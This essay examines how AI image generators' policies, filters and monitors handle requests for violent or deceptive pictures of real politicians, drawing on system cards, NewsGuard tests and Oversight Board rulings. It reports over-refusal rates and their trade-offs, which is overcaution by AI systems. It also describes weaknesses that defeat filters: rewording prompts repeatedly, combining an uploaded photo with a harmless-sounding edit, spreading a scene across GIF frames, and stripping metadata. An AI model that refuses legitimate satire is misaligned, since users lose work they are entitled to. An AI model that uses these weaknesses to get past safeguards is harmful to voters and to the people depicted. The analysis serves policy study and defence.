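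None of the violent examples in the Reuters report involved a politician. If the same rule applied to politicians, Meta's model could show the senator punching the protester but not killing her. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, pointed out in the same report that producing troubling content is different from letting a user post it, and that the legal consequences of this difference are not yet settled. Meta's internal rule on disclaimers seems to overlook the difference. The experiments on warnings also suggest that a disclaimer would undo only part of the damage.

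By July 2026 Meta was describing a stricter rule, telling reporters that its image tool had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). It was defending a new feature that let anyone tag an adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and they were not notified when a stranger used their face. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the talent agency CAA objected, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Meta dropped the feature the same week, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's Reuters report, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

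Meta now requires a person's permission before others can create images of them, according to its help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. Users upload photographs of themselves and choose whether only they, approved followers, mutual followers or everyone can put them in a picture. They are notified when someone posts a video that includes them, and they can delete it. The permission requirement seems to conflict with Meta's separate help page on public figures. Most likely, the permission system covers people whom users add by name from their contacts, while the model draws some famous people from what it learned in training. If so, ministers in the second group would not be notified of videos that include them or be able to delete them.

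### Chinese video models

Two of the most capable video generators outside the United States are Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Their rules on real people build on Chinese law. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to tell users to get the consent of the person they are imitating. Generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or promotes violence, and protect people's likeness and reputation. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI content visibly and in the file's metadata.

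None of these rules makes an exception for satire of the powerful, and the state comes first among the interests they protect. When Kling opened to the public in July 2024, TechCrunch found that it would not show Xi Jinping even walking down a street. Foreign celebrities had less protection. In February 2026 a Seedance clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread worldwide. Like the images discussed here, it showed recognisable living people in a lifelike fight that never took place. American film studios, which had lawyers to pursue the matter, protested, and ByteDance promised better safeguards against the unauthorised use of people's likenesses.

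The table sets the rules side by side. "None" means that the company's published rules contain no such provision.

| Company | Real people | Violence | Deception or false light | Satire exception | Elections | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed, but not without consent if the result "could confuse authenticity" | No threats or promotion of violence; limits on graphic photorealism | Bans deceit, impersonation and defamation | None in the usage policies | Bans campaigning and interference | Form for public figures, introduced in 2025 |
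| Google | No stated ban on politicians | No incitement; no gratuitous violence in Gemini | Bans impersonation and some misleading claims made "in order to deceive" | Discretionary, for art or public benefit | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | None |
| SpaceXSI | Allowed | Bans promoting serious harm, not depicting it | Bans defamatory and false-light depictions | None | None | None |
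| Midjourney | Allowed unless the image could harass, defame or harm | Treats a shooting as gore | Bans deception and disinformation | None | Bans campaign images | None |
| Meta | "Certain public figures"; permission for others | Aims to block violent images of real people | Aims to block defamatory images of real people | Limited, in the Community Standards | Community Standards apply | Permission settings instead |
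| Kling and Seedance (Chinese law) | Consent for imitating a face or voice | No promotion of violence | Labels required; harmful falsehoods banned | None | Censorship of sensitive politics | Consent instead |

All five American companies would probably refuse a request for a photorealistic picture of the senator shooting a protester if the user meant to fool voters with it. They differ on the drawn version, which Midjourney's rules forbid, SpaceXSI's allow and OpenAI's probably allow.

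### What the tools produce

In late 2025, Google's new image model, Nano Banana Pro, produced pictures to support all 30 false claims in a NewsGuard test on the first attempt, although Google's written rules suggest it would refuse some requests, at least for obvious political hoaxes. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes the test. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, chose claims that had recently spread online, five from each of six areas such as US politics, health and Russian influence operations.

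The model drew the public figures in all nine prompts that involved them, including Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. One picture showed Kennedy at a government podium announcing an invented link between a painkiller and autism. When NewsGuard asked Google for comment, Google asked to see the images, received samples and did not comment on them.

The model refused none of the 30 prompts. The sample is small, but a model that refused one in ten prompts of this kind would get through 30 without a refusal only about 4 percent of the time. The conclusion is weaker for the nine prompts about public figures, since a model that refused a quarter of such prompts would still answer all nine about one time in thirteen. None of the examples in NewsGuard's report shows a politician hurting somebody. The closest is a fake news broadcast about an Israeli threat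 to assassinate two American commentators. Google's rules on violence might have stopped some pictures of politicians hurting people.

In that picture, the model also put one of the television channel's real presenters, Nicolle Wallace, on the screen, though the prompt mentioned the channel but not her. In another case it supplied the name of a company's chief executive for a fake social media post. NewsGuard counted three such additions. Additions like these would weaken a defence under Section 230 because the user didn't request them.

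The 30 pictures did not clearly break Google's policy, despite what the headline suggests. The rule on democratic processes forbids misleading claims that the user makes "in order to deceive", and NewsGuard's short prompts did not reveal a purpose. Google could say that a picture breaks the rule only once somebody posts it as real. The rule would then be nearly useless when the picture is made, the only time Google is sure to see it.

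Midjourney's written rules did not predict its behaviour either. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make several popular image generators produce election disinformation. Nover reports that it succeeded in 41 percent of attempts overall and in 65 percent with Midjourney, the worst result of any generator tested. The pictures included Biden ill in a hospital bed and Trump in a jail cell. Midjourney blocked requests for images of both men a few weeks later, and when NewsGuard tested it that August, it refused every such request. The timing suggests that the bad result prompted the block, although Holz said the reason was his dislike of policing politics.

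In an earlier case, Midjourney enforced its rules after the fact. In 2023 an artist named Justin Brown used it to make a series of pictures of politicians cheating on their spouses. He generated them without trouble, and the company banned him only after the series attracted attention on Reddit, according to Futurism. Midjourney gave him no direct explanation, but he noticed the timing. Other users could have been making the same kind of pictures in private without anyone complaining.

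More recent tests come mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI's September 2026 system card reports that its safeguards let through fewer than 2 percent of the prompts written to produce forbidden images. It scores politics separately from violence and gore, though a picture of a senator shooting someone belongs to both categories. Because OpenAI wrote the prompts and an automated grader applied the company's own policy, the figure measures how well OpenAI enforces its rules as it understands them. The card doesn't report how many legitimate cartoons of politicians the same safeguards refuse.

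## How the filters apply the rules

OpenAI's users make about 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Staff can't check each image before the user receives it, so software has to interpret the written rules. The user sees only the result, which may be the requested picture, a milder version, or a refusal.

### One prompt through OpenAI's checks

In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the generator it released in September 2026, OpenAI describes how ChatGPT handles requests such as one for a photorealistic picture of a senator shooting a protester.

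A language model checks the wording of each request against OpenAI's policy before the request reaches the generator, and the system refuses anything that appears to break the policy. The version released in April used classifiers for this step, simpler models that sort text into categories. A language model ought to better handle "a cartoon of the senator shooting down the bill", where the violence is only a figure of speech, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison.

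A request that passes goes to the safety monitor, a separate model that checks the prompt and any photographs the user uploads. This matters most for the protester, because a user could upload her picture and type "add a red stain to her dress". Neither the photograph nor the sentence looks alarming by itself, but OpenAI analyses them together to catch malicious edits of this kind. OpenAI also trains the monitor to reason about "prompt intent", which it did not mention in the April card.

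The generator may then make a different picture from the one the user wanted. In April OpenAI introduced a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a request that breaks the rules into an acceptable picture, so the senator might end up shouting at the protester with no gun in his hand. That is good if the user wanted to fool voters, but a cartoonist would lose her joke and might not realise that a safety rule was the reason.

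Finally, the monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Earlier checks can't catch details the generator added on its own, such as a gun at a rally or a wound. If the monitor finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

A picture has to pass every check, so another check can only reduce the number that get through. Some of the pictures it stops will be ones the rules allow.

### Google's separate detectors

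Google's developer documentation for Imagen, its family of image models, describes a different design, with separate detectors for different kinds of content. One is for "celebrity", which means a photorealistic picture of a well-known person, and another is for "violence". This lets engineers test each detector separately and lets developers find out which category caused a refusal.

Separate scores for celebrities and violence work poorly for pictures that contain both, because the scores don't record who did what to whom. Three photorealistic pictures could show a senator shooting a protester, the protester shooting the senator, and the senator kneeling beside a protester whom somebody else has shot. Each contains a famous face and a gunshot wound, so all three could get the same celebrity and violence scores. Any rule that uses only those scores would then have to treat the pictures alike.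 Whether Google blocked pictures when either score was high or only when both were, it would have to allow the picture of the senator shooting a protester or refuse the one of the senator comforting a victim.

The filters capture even less about satire, which depends on how the scene relates to something outside it, such as the senator's vote on a policing bill. Adding a "satire" detector would not help much, because it would probably learn what satire usually looks like. It would then pass a hoax with a few cartoonish touches and fail to recognize the deadpan parody that The Onion defended in its brief. The celebrity detector does make one useful distinction, since it covers only photorealistic pictures. A drawing of the senator with a gun would only have to get past the violence detector.

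Google evidently doesn't block celebrities in all its products, since Nano Banana Pro drew every public figure that NewsGuard asked for.

A model that interprets the whole scene, such as OpenAI's monitor, can in principle distinguish an attacker from a mourner. It is hard to know how reliably the monitor does this, because OpenAI sorts its published results into separate categories.

### How many forbidden pictures get through

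OpenAI published its most detailed figures in April, in the card for Images 2.0. It wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the generator, and had a grading model judge each picture ten times. The consensus was that 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The check on the prompt would have caught 529 of those by itself, and the monitor's check on the picture would have caught 598. Together, the two checks caught 658, or 96.1 percent, and missed 27.

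The prompt check alone caught 60 of the 658. In some of these cases the user's words may have revealed something the picture didn't, for example that the man on his knees was a real politician. The monitor alone caught another 129, presumably because the prompts sounded harmless.

Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters were worse at catching them. Only 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, or 6.7 percent compared with 22 percent in the ordinary mode. The filters missed 58 of the 464, or 12.5 percent, probably because the generator had already softened the blatant requests and the remaining violations were subtler. The two effects almost cancel out, so in both modes a little under 0.9 percent of attempts ended with a forbidden picture that the filters would have let through.

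That rate is for one attempt, but somebody who wants a particular fake can rephrase the request a hundred times. If each attempt had an independent 0.9 percent chance, that person would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but a determined user's chance of success must still be higher than the rate for a single prompt.

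OpenAI broke down its results for Images 2.5 by category. It tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. The table gives the four categories that could apply to the senator's picture.

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: forbidden picture shown | Flare: forbidden picture shown | Images 2.0: forbidden picture shown |
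|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All categories tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's apparently excellent figures for political and violence prompts rest on very few forbidden pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages fit one forbidden picture in 282 political prompts and three in 467 violence prompts. If so, the true rate for political prompts like these could plausibly be as high as 2 percent. The apparent improvement in the political category since Images 2.0 would be a fall from three forbidden pictures to one, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant.

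It is also unclear which row covers the image of the senator. OpenAI does not define "political", which could cover fake ballots and campaign posters as well as deepfakes. The "other" category, which includes fabricated depictions of real people, fits the image better, and Sunburst's failure rate there is almost five times its political rate. Because no row combines a real politician with violence, a generator could do well on gory fantasy scenes and fake campaign posters but badly on this image.

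The choice of prompts greatly affects the results. Images 2.0 let through forbidden pictures in just under 0.9 percent of attempts in April and 1.64 percent in September, when the prompts were different. The newer prompts may have been harder, or OpenAI may have graded the pictures differently, so readers can't tell from figures in different cards whether the filters are improving.

OpenAI warns that the grader's automated labels may contain errors. Errors that the grader shares with the monitor are probably a bigger problem than random ones. If both classify a realistic shooting without blood as nonviolent, the monitor will let the picture through and the grader will count it as safe. Running the grader ten times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

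### How many allowed pictures the filters refuse

None of these figures measures how often the filters block pictures that the rules allow, which the industry calls over-refusal. A filter that blocked every request would score perfectly in both 2026 cards. OpenAI could have measured part of the problem from the April test, in which the grader judged 2,427 pictures acceptable, but it did not report how many of those the filters would have blocked.

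OpenAI published over-refusal rates in March 2025 for the image generator built on GPT-4o. As an additional check in that system, the chat model could refuse to pass a request to the image tool. OpenAI tested the system with and without these chat refusals on 1,266 prompts from human testers about violent, abusive or hateful imagery. Adding the refusals cut the rate of forbidden pictures from 8.6 percent to 4.8 percent, but raised the share of allowed requests that were wrongly refused from 8.3 percent to 20.5 percent.

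If OpenAI calculated both rates over the full set of prompts, which the card doesn't make clear, the chat refusals stopped about 48 forbidden pictures and about 154 allowed ones. Blocking three allowed pictures for each forbidden one is worthwhile if the forbidden ones are lifelike fakes of a senator killing somebody, but not if most of them are crude cartoons. The category combines violence with hateful symbols and self-harm, so the figures don't show which case applies. The ratio was worse on a second set of 1,627 prompts that OpenAI generated automatically, where the chat refusals reduced forbidden pictures by less than one percentage point and raised wrong refusals by almost seven.

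Refusals were much rarer on prompts that resembled ordinary use, where the system correctly complied with 99.6 percent of allowed requests without the chat refusals and 99.3 percent with them. Most people making everyday requests will never notice the filters. A political cartoonist who regularly asks for guns, blood and famous faces writes prompts much more like the testers', so her refusal rate is probably closer to one in five than to one in 140. If the 2025 rate on ordinary prompts still held, which is only a guess, the system would wrongly refuse something like 28 million requests a week at OpenAI's current scale.

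In both 2026 cards, OpenAI says it has since moved from "taxonomy-matching", which means checking whether a picture belongs to a banned category, to judging the harm the picture could really do. That should favour satire, because a drawing of the senator with a gun matches the category "violence" but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Without new over-refusal figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change has helped satire.

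OpenAI has also replaced the generator it tested in September. It released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for the new model. Images 2.6 can make GIFs, which are harder to check than still pictures. One frame may show the senator raising his arm, the next a flash and the last a woman lying on the ground. Each could pass as a still, so the monitor has to check the frames in sequence to recognise a shooting.

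### What outside testers found

Outside tests give a much worse impression than OpenAI's own. In October 2026, NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new generator made pictures with false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 percent of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). OpenAI's tests a few weeks earlier had found a failure rate of 0.35 percent for political prompts.

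Both figures may be correct, because the two organisations count different things. NewsGuard counts a failure when the picture supports a false claim. OpenAI counts one when its grader finds a breach of its policy, and OpenAI puts 90.4 percent of the political prompts in its test under "safe picture". That group may include pictures that NewsGuard would call failures. For example, a grader focused on serious harm might well accept a fake that embarrasses a candidate without hurting anyone. If so, the two organisations disagree about what the rules mean, and a better filter would not resolve that.

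In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated disinformation tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, had run on six image generators in the spring. They found real safety improvements at only one company. The tests covered election fakes, not violence, so they are indirect evidence about the senator's picture.

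OpenAI's older filters stopped more fakes by a cruder method. NewsGuard gave 20 prompts based on false stories to three generators of the DALL·E period. Grok made usable fakes for 16, Midjourney for nine and DALL·E for two. DALL·E's block on public figures probably explains much of its low score, but it also caught harmless requests. Greene (2025) notes that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets in the month before the 2024 presidential election. Nobody has published how many of those requests were for jokes, school projects or plain portraits.

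NewsGuard's most recent test, published on December 4, found that ChatGPT readily made false front pages of real newspapers with invented claims about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026). The headline on a fake front page is part of the picture, so the monitor can check it before the user gets the file, unlike a caption that the user adds later. A picture of the senator with a gun under a real newspaper's name and the words "Senator shoots protester" is about as clear a claim of fact as a still image can make. This should be one of the easier cases for a filter that reasons about the whole scene, so the test suggests that OpenAI either permits such pages or isn't catching them.

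### Marks in the file

Once a picture passes the last check, the provider can do little except mark it. OpenAI marks its pictures as AI-made with metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and with an invisible watermark in the pixels. In March 2025 it relied on the metadata and an internal tool for recognising its own pictures. It added a watermark with Images 2.0, and with Images 2.5 it adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

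Metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and many social networks have discarded metadata when users upload pictures. A watermark in the pixels usually survives a screenshot, though heavy editing can damage it. But few viewers will check for a watermark, so once the picture of the senator has been forwarded a few times, almost everyone who sees it will see only what looks like a photograph.

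Like a visible AI label, a provenance signal shows only how a picture was made. A missing signal doesn't prove that a picture is real, because people can run some generators on their own computers without adding a mark. A signal can also mislead. If somebody asked a generator to brighten a real photograph of a senator hitting a protester, the edited version could carry the generator's watermark. The senator could then cite the watermark to call a genuine picture fake, and viewers have already shown that they may reward politicians who make that claim.

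Provenance signals are more useful to investigators than to viewers. If the senator's lawyers find the watermark, they know which companies may have made the picture and can ask a court to order those companies to disclose the account and the prompt. The watermark doesn't identify the user, and a company can hand over only the records it has kept.

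## Whether intent can be read from a prompt and its context

Several of the rules that apply to the senator's picture depend on the user's state of mind. Some of Google's bans require an aim to deceive, incitement in American law requires intent, and a true threat requires at least recklessness. A court can spend months examining witnesses and seized phones to determine the user's state of mind, while an image generator has a few seconds to judge it, often from a single sentence.

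### How human reviewers do it

The Oversight Board's published rulings are the best public record of people judging intent from political posts. The Board is a group of outside experts that Meta set up and funds to review its decisions about particular posts. Meta has to follow the rulings on those posts, and the Board publishes its reasons, including those of members who disagreed. The cases closest to the senator's picture concern calls for a leader's death, a leader's threats against his opponents, and doctored videos.

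The Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision concerns a comment that a Facebook user in the United States posted in December 2020. The comment adapted a familiar cartoon of a sweating man who can't choose between two red buttons. A Turkish flag covered the man's face, and the buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Two moderators agreed that the comment broke a rule but disagreed about which one. Facebook defended the removal by arguing that the man could be embracing or condemning the statements.

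Most of the Board's members thought the user's intent was clear. People normally use this cartoon to point out a contradiction, and the flag attributed both claims to the Turkish government. The user had also added a thinking-face emoji, which people often use sarcastically. A minority looked at the same evidence and thought the user might agree with the statements. They added that the user had not managed to explain the joke. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but thought its target must be clear. The uncaptioned picture of the senator would fail that test, because viewers can't tell whether its maker despises the senator or the protester.

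Facebook had already dropped a general exception for humour from its hate speech rules because it couldn't define what people find funny in a way its reviewers could apply at scale. It kept a narrower, unpublished exception for satire, which covered irony, exaggeration or mockery used "with the intent to expose or critique". Applying this exception still required reviewers to judge intent, which is hardly easier than judging whether something is a joke.

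In July 2022, a user posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, whose beard formed a fist gripping a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei". A moderator removed the post under an internal formula that banned any "death to" statement about a "high-risk person", a group that included every head of state. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) overturned the removal. Language experts had confirmed that Iranian protesters commonly use the phrase to mean "down with". The drawing was plainly about the treatment of women. The user had also posted it days before an official celebration of the compulsory hijab, when critics of the government often protest.

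The Board refused to make this a general rule about the phrase "death to". It thought the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would be different, because of the religious decree calling for his death and the attempts on his life. It also distinguished the storming of the Capitol, because politicians were in obvious danger and "death to" is not a normal political idiom in English. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, Meta accepted the ruling for Iran but pointed to its "limited ability to know someone's intent".

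Meta's old formula worked like an image filter that refuses any image showing a famous face and a gun together. Such a rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it removes a good deal of legitimate protest.

Reviewers who know the language and the politics can still misjudge intent. In January 2024, a user of Meta's Threads replied to a post about Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, and his party's fundraising scandal. The reply contained hashtags with a Japanese phrase meaning "drop dead". Two Japanese-speaking reviewers in turn judged that it broke the rule against threats. The Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* found that the phrase usually expresses dislike. The user had also written "hah" and demanded an explanation before the national legislature, which presumably means the user was not calling for anyone's death.

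The reviewers had some reason for caution, since an assassin had killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 and an attacker had used a pipe bomb at a Kishida campaign speech in 2023. Meta also doesn't let its ordinary reviewers judge whether a threat is credible, so their mistake reflects their instructions as much as their understanding of Japanese.

Context can also make a speech look worse. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, responded in a live Facebook video to opponents who had accused his party of stealing votes. He told them to choose between the legal system and "a bat", named individuals, and talked about sending "gangsters" to people's homes. Two reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy experts found one but left the video up as newsworthy.

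In *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), the Oversight Board found an unequivocal intent to commit violence in a video of Hun Sen's January speech and ordered Meta to remove it. The Board relied on how specific the threats were, on his 14 million followers and on his record. In 2015 he had warned of attacks on the opposition if anyone protested against his visit to France, and a mob then beat two opposition members of parliament. Human Rights Watch connected several later assaults to the January speech. About 22 minutes after making the threats, Hun Sen said "we don't incite people", but the Board still found intent. A speaker's denial is weak evidence when his record and the rest of his speech contradict it.

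### When reviewers judge the picture instead

The Oversight Board took a different approach in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). Somebody had taken real footage of Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter and looped the moment when his hand touched her chest, so that he seemed to be groping her. The caption on the seven-second video called him a "sick pedophile". The person who posted it declined to make a statement, but the Board didn't need one to reach its decision, because Meta's rule then covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. The Board also considered whether the editing would mislead an average user, and most members thought the loop was obvious.

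Meta told the Board that it makes this judgement by looking for visible flaws, such as unnatural facial movements or lips out of sync with the sound, and by checking the caption for a disclaimer. It assumes that a video won't mislead if it is clearly satire or shows something impossible, such as a person surfing on the moon. None of these checks requires knowing what the uploader intended. But a photorealistic picture of a senator firing a gun may have no visible flaws and shows nothing impossible, so Meta could assume it won't mislead only if it were clearly satirical on other grounds.

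Board members also disagreed when judging the looped video by its appearance. A minority thought it could still mislead an average user, and some members would have removed it because viewers might mistake it for evidence of a serious crime. That objection applies more strongly to a lifelike picture of a shooting.

Meta has recently treated some AI videos as satire on little evidence. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The user didn't disclose that the video was AI-generated, and the caption of the album it appeared in accused the councillor of tax evasion without evidence. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta decided that the video needed no AI label, partly because it was "satirical",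 had attracted little engagement and did not appear during an election or crisis.

Meta's view is understandable, since the invented line exaggerates the position of people who defend asylum seekers. But the exaggeration works as satire only for viewers who know that she never said it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published on September 17, 2026, a majority of the Oversight Board ordered the video's removal as hate speech against refugees and said it would otherwise have needed a "High Risk AI" label. Some members saw no hate speech, because they thought the video targeted the councillor's alleged views. Some wanted a milder label, and others would have removed the video as misinformation.

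Meta used the same reasoning for an eight-second video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, losing his temper over campaign phone calls. The caption linked the video to an interview he had walked out of and presented it as the reason he had been "raging". Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) that the video seemed "intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to seriously deceive the public. The Oversight Board took the case but dropped it after the user deleted the post (*Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

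The EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, had objected in a public comment that satirical intent shouldn't exempt AI content from labels. It argued that Meta should label any video that could reasonably mislead a significant part of the public. This seems right for labels, which do little harm to satirists. The same rule would be harsher for a generator that can't label its images and can only make the picture or refuse.

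The account that posts an image is sometimes the best evidence of deception. A fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran drew more than 700,000 views. The account that posted it presented itself as a news outlet, but someone in the Philippines ran it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026). The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have given the video a "High Risk AI" label (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, 2026). The same video on a film-maker's page would have raised much less suspicion.

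### What a generator can see

A generator has different clues to intent available than a platform moderator does. The table lists the main ones as they might apply to the senator's picture.

| Clue | What it can suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Make it look like leaked footage" suggests a hoax; a mention of the senator's vote suggests comment | Most prompts are short, and a careful liar leaves his purpose out |
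| Visual style | A security-camera look suggests a wish to be believed | Photorealism is popular, and deadpan jokes need it |
| Text inside the picture | A real newspaper's name or a home address makes a claim or marks a target | The user can add text later with other software |
| Uploaded photographs | A private woman's photograph suggests harassment | Cartoonists work from photographs too |
| Earlier turns in the conversation | Several drafts of a punchline suggest satire; a question about where the protester lives doesn't | A new conversation removes them |
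| Account history | Years of political cartoons, or forty pictures of the same victim | New accounts have none |
| Current events | An attack on a politician that morning makes celebration more likely | The same news makes satire more likely |

Combinations of clues reveal much more about intent than single clues. A security-camera style or the name of a real street means little on its own. A prompt that combines both with yesterday's date in the corner of the frame describes an image that looks like evidence, and few jokes need all three details.

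Repeated attempts are hard to interpret because hoaxers and cartoonists will both reword a request after a refusal. The changes a user makes are more useful evidence than the number of attempts. A user who gives up the photographic style to keep a political joke probably cares about the joke, but one who drops every political reference to keep the photographic style gives the monitor reason to worry.

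A provider that wants to use account history has to keep and analyse it. OpenAI does something similar to detect biological misuse of its image tools. Automated systems and human reviewers examine conversations after the fact, and the company suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. Extending this to political images would catch somebody who generates images of the same councillor's corpse every week. The company would also be compiling a record of which politicians each user mocks, and governments could demand that record. When people reach the model through another company's app, the provider may know only the app's account and nothing about the person typing.

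The Oversight Board relied on captions, audiences and the timing of posts, none of which exist yet when a user requests an image. A prompt for the two-buttons cartoon would have included the format and the flag, but not the emoji, which was part of the comment. A prompt for Khamenei's beard drawn as a fist could have left out that the picture would appear days before a protest. In the Haifa case, the most damning fact was the false news outlet, which a prompt need not mention. The provider can know the date of a request, but a user may keep a picture for months and post it the morning after a real shooting.

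### Why a good detector still accuses mostly innocent people

Suppose a provider builds a detector for users who want to incite violence. The figures in this example are invented, because no provider has published how many of its users mean to incite anyone. Out of 100,000 requests for pictures of politicians committing violence, 100 come from users who want to incite an attack. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

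| | Meant to incite | Not meant to incite | Total | Share of the total meant to incite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged, if 10% of innocent requests trigger the detector | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, if 1% of innocent requests trigger it | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is guilty. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent raises that share to about one in twelve. Catching more of the guilty users barely helps. If the detector caught all 100 of them but kept the 10 percent false-alarm rate, only 1 percent of the users it flagged would be guilty.

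Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change a probability. Under it, the odds that a flagged request is guilty equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by how many times more often the detector flags guilty requests than innocent ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 999. The 10 percent detector flags guilty requests nine times as often as innocent ones, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 999. For a flagged request to be as likely guilty as innocent, the detector would have to flag guilty requests 999 times as often, which means wrongly flagging only about one innocent request in 1,100.

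Few clues in a prompt are strong evidence of intent. The word "blood" might be twice as common in the prompts of people who want an attack as in other prompts. A request that combines a photograph of a named organiser, her address and the words "finish the job tonight" might well be thousands of times more common, because innocent people almost never ask for that. Most users who mean harm won't reveal it so clearly.

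A detector's flags are more often correct when the purpose it looks for is more common. Hoaxers presumably outnumber would-be inciters, especially among people who ask for body camera footage of a named senator. If one such request in 20 came from a hoaxer, the original detector, with its 10 percent false alarm rate, would be right about 32 percent of the users it flagged. A filter's flags should therefore be more reliable for deception than for incitement, even if its error rates are the same for both.

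The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Asking about 10,000 people whether they would accept a cartoon instead is a small nuisance. Closing their accounts would be unjust to nearly all of them, and sending their names to the police would also make the 90 real cases hard to find among 9,990 false alarms. The 10 inciters the detector missed would get their pictures in any case.

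### How well models recognise satire and intent

How well a detector can judge intent depends on how well it understands the picture. In *When 'YES' Meets 'BUT'*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 1,262 comics whose humour depends on a contradiction between panels to test AI models that can interpret images. The tasks ranged from describing the comic to explaining what the contradiction means. Even the best models did significantly worse than people. The models often misperceived a detail, overlooked the element the joke depended on, or invented something that wasn't there.

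The models in that test are several generations old, and their successors almost certainly do better. But the comics were easier in one respect, because both halves of the contradiction were on the page. A drawing of the senator shooting a protester shows only one half. The other half is his vote on the policing bill, which a model has to know about or look up to recognise the criticism.

Such material has no single human answer for a model to match. The Oversight Board's members disagreed about the "two buttons" meme even after reading 23 public comments and commissioning research. If a provider trains its monitor on labels from individual reviewers working quickly, the monitor will learn their mistakes, including the kind the two Japanese-speaking reviewers made.

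Benchmarks for over-refusal measure the opposite error, refusing harmless prompts. The largest early one for image generators is OVERT, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025). It has 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, in nine categories, and 1,785 harmful prompts, so that a model can't score well by accepting everything. Cheng and colleagues found over-refusal in many categories across the leading models they tested. They also tried rewriting prompts to get models to accept them, but the rewrites often lost the original meaning.

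OVERT's prompts are synthetic, and each has a fixed label. A fixed label works well for a request whose wording shows that it is harmless, but poorly for the request for the senator's picture, because a satirist and a hoaxer can write the same eight words and no single label would be right for both.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun et al., 2025) studied this problem for text by pairing requests with different descriptions of their context and asking people whether it was safe for a chatbot to answer. The context changed people's judgements substantially. Language models often disagreed with the human judges, and the commercial models did so particularly by treating requests as unsafe when the context made them safe. But the test's descriptions were true by design, whereas real users write their own and may be lying.

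In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI propose relying less on intent. They trained chatbots to give the most useful answer that stays within the safety rules, instead of refusing users judged to have bad intentions. They reported that this made the models safer and more helpful, with the biggest safety gains on questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The method doesn't carry over fully to pictures. A general answer about a dangerous chemical still teaches a student something, but a picture of a senator merely frowning at a protester may be useless to someone who wanted to say that the senator's vote would get people killed.

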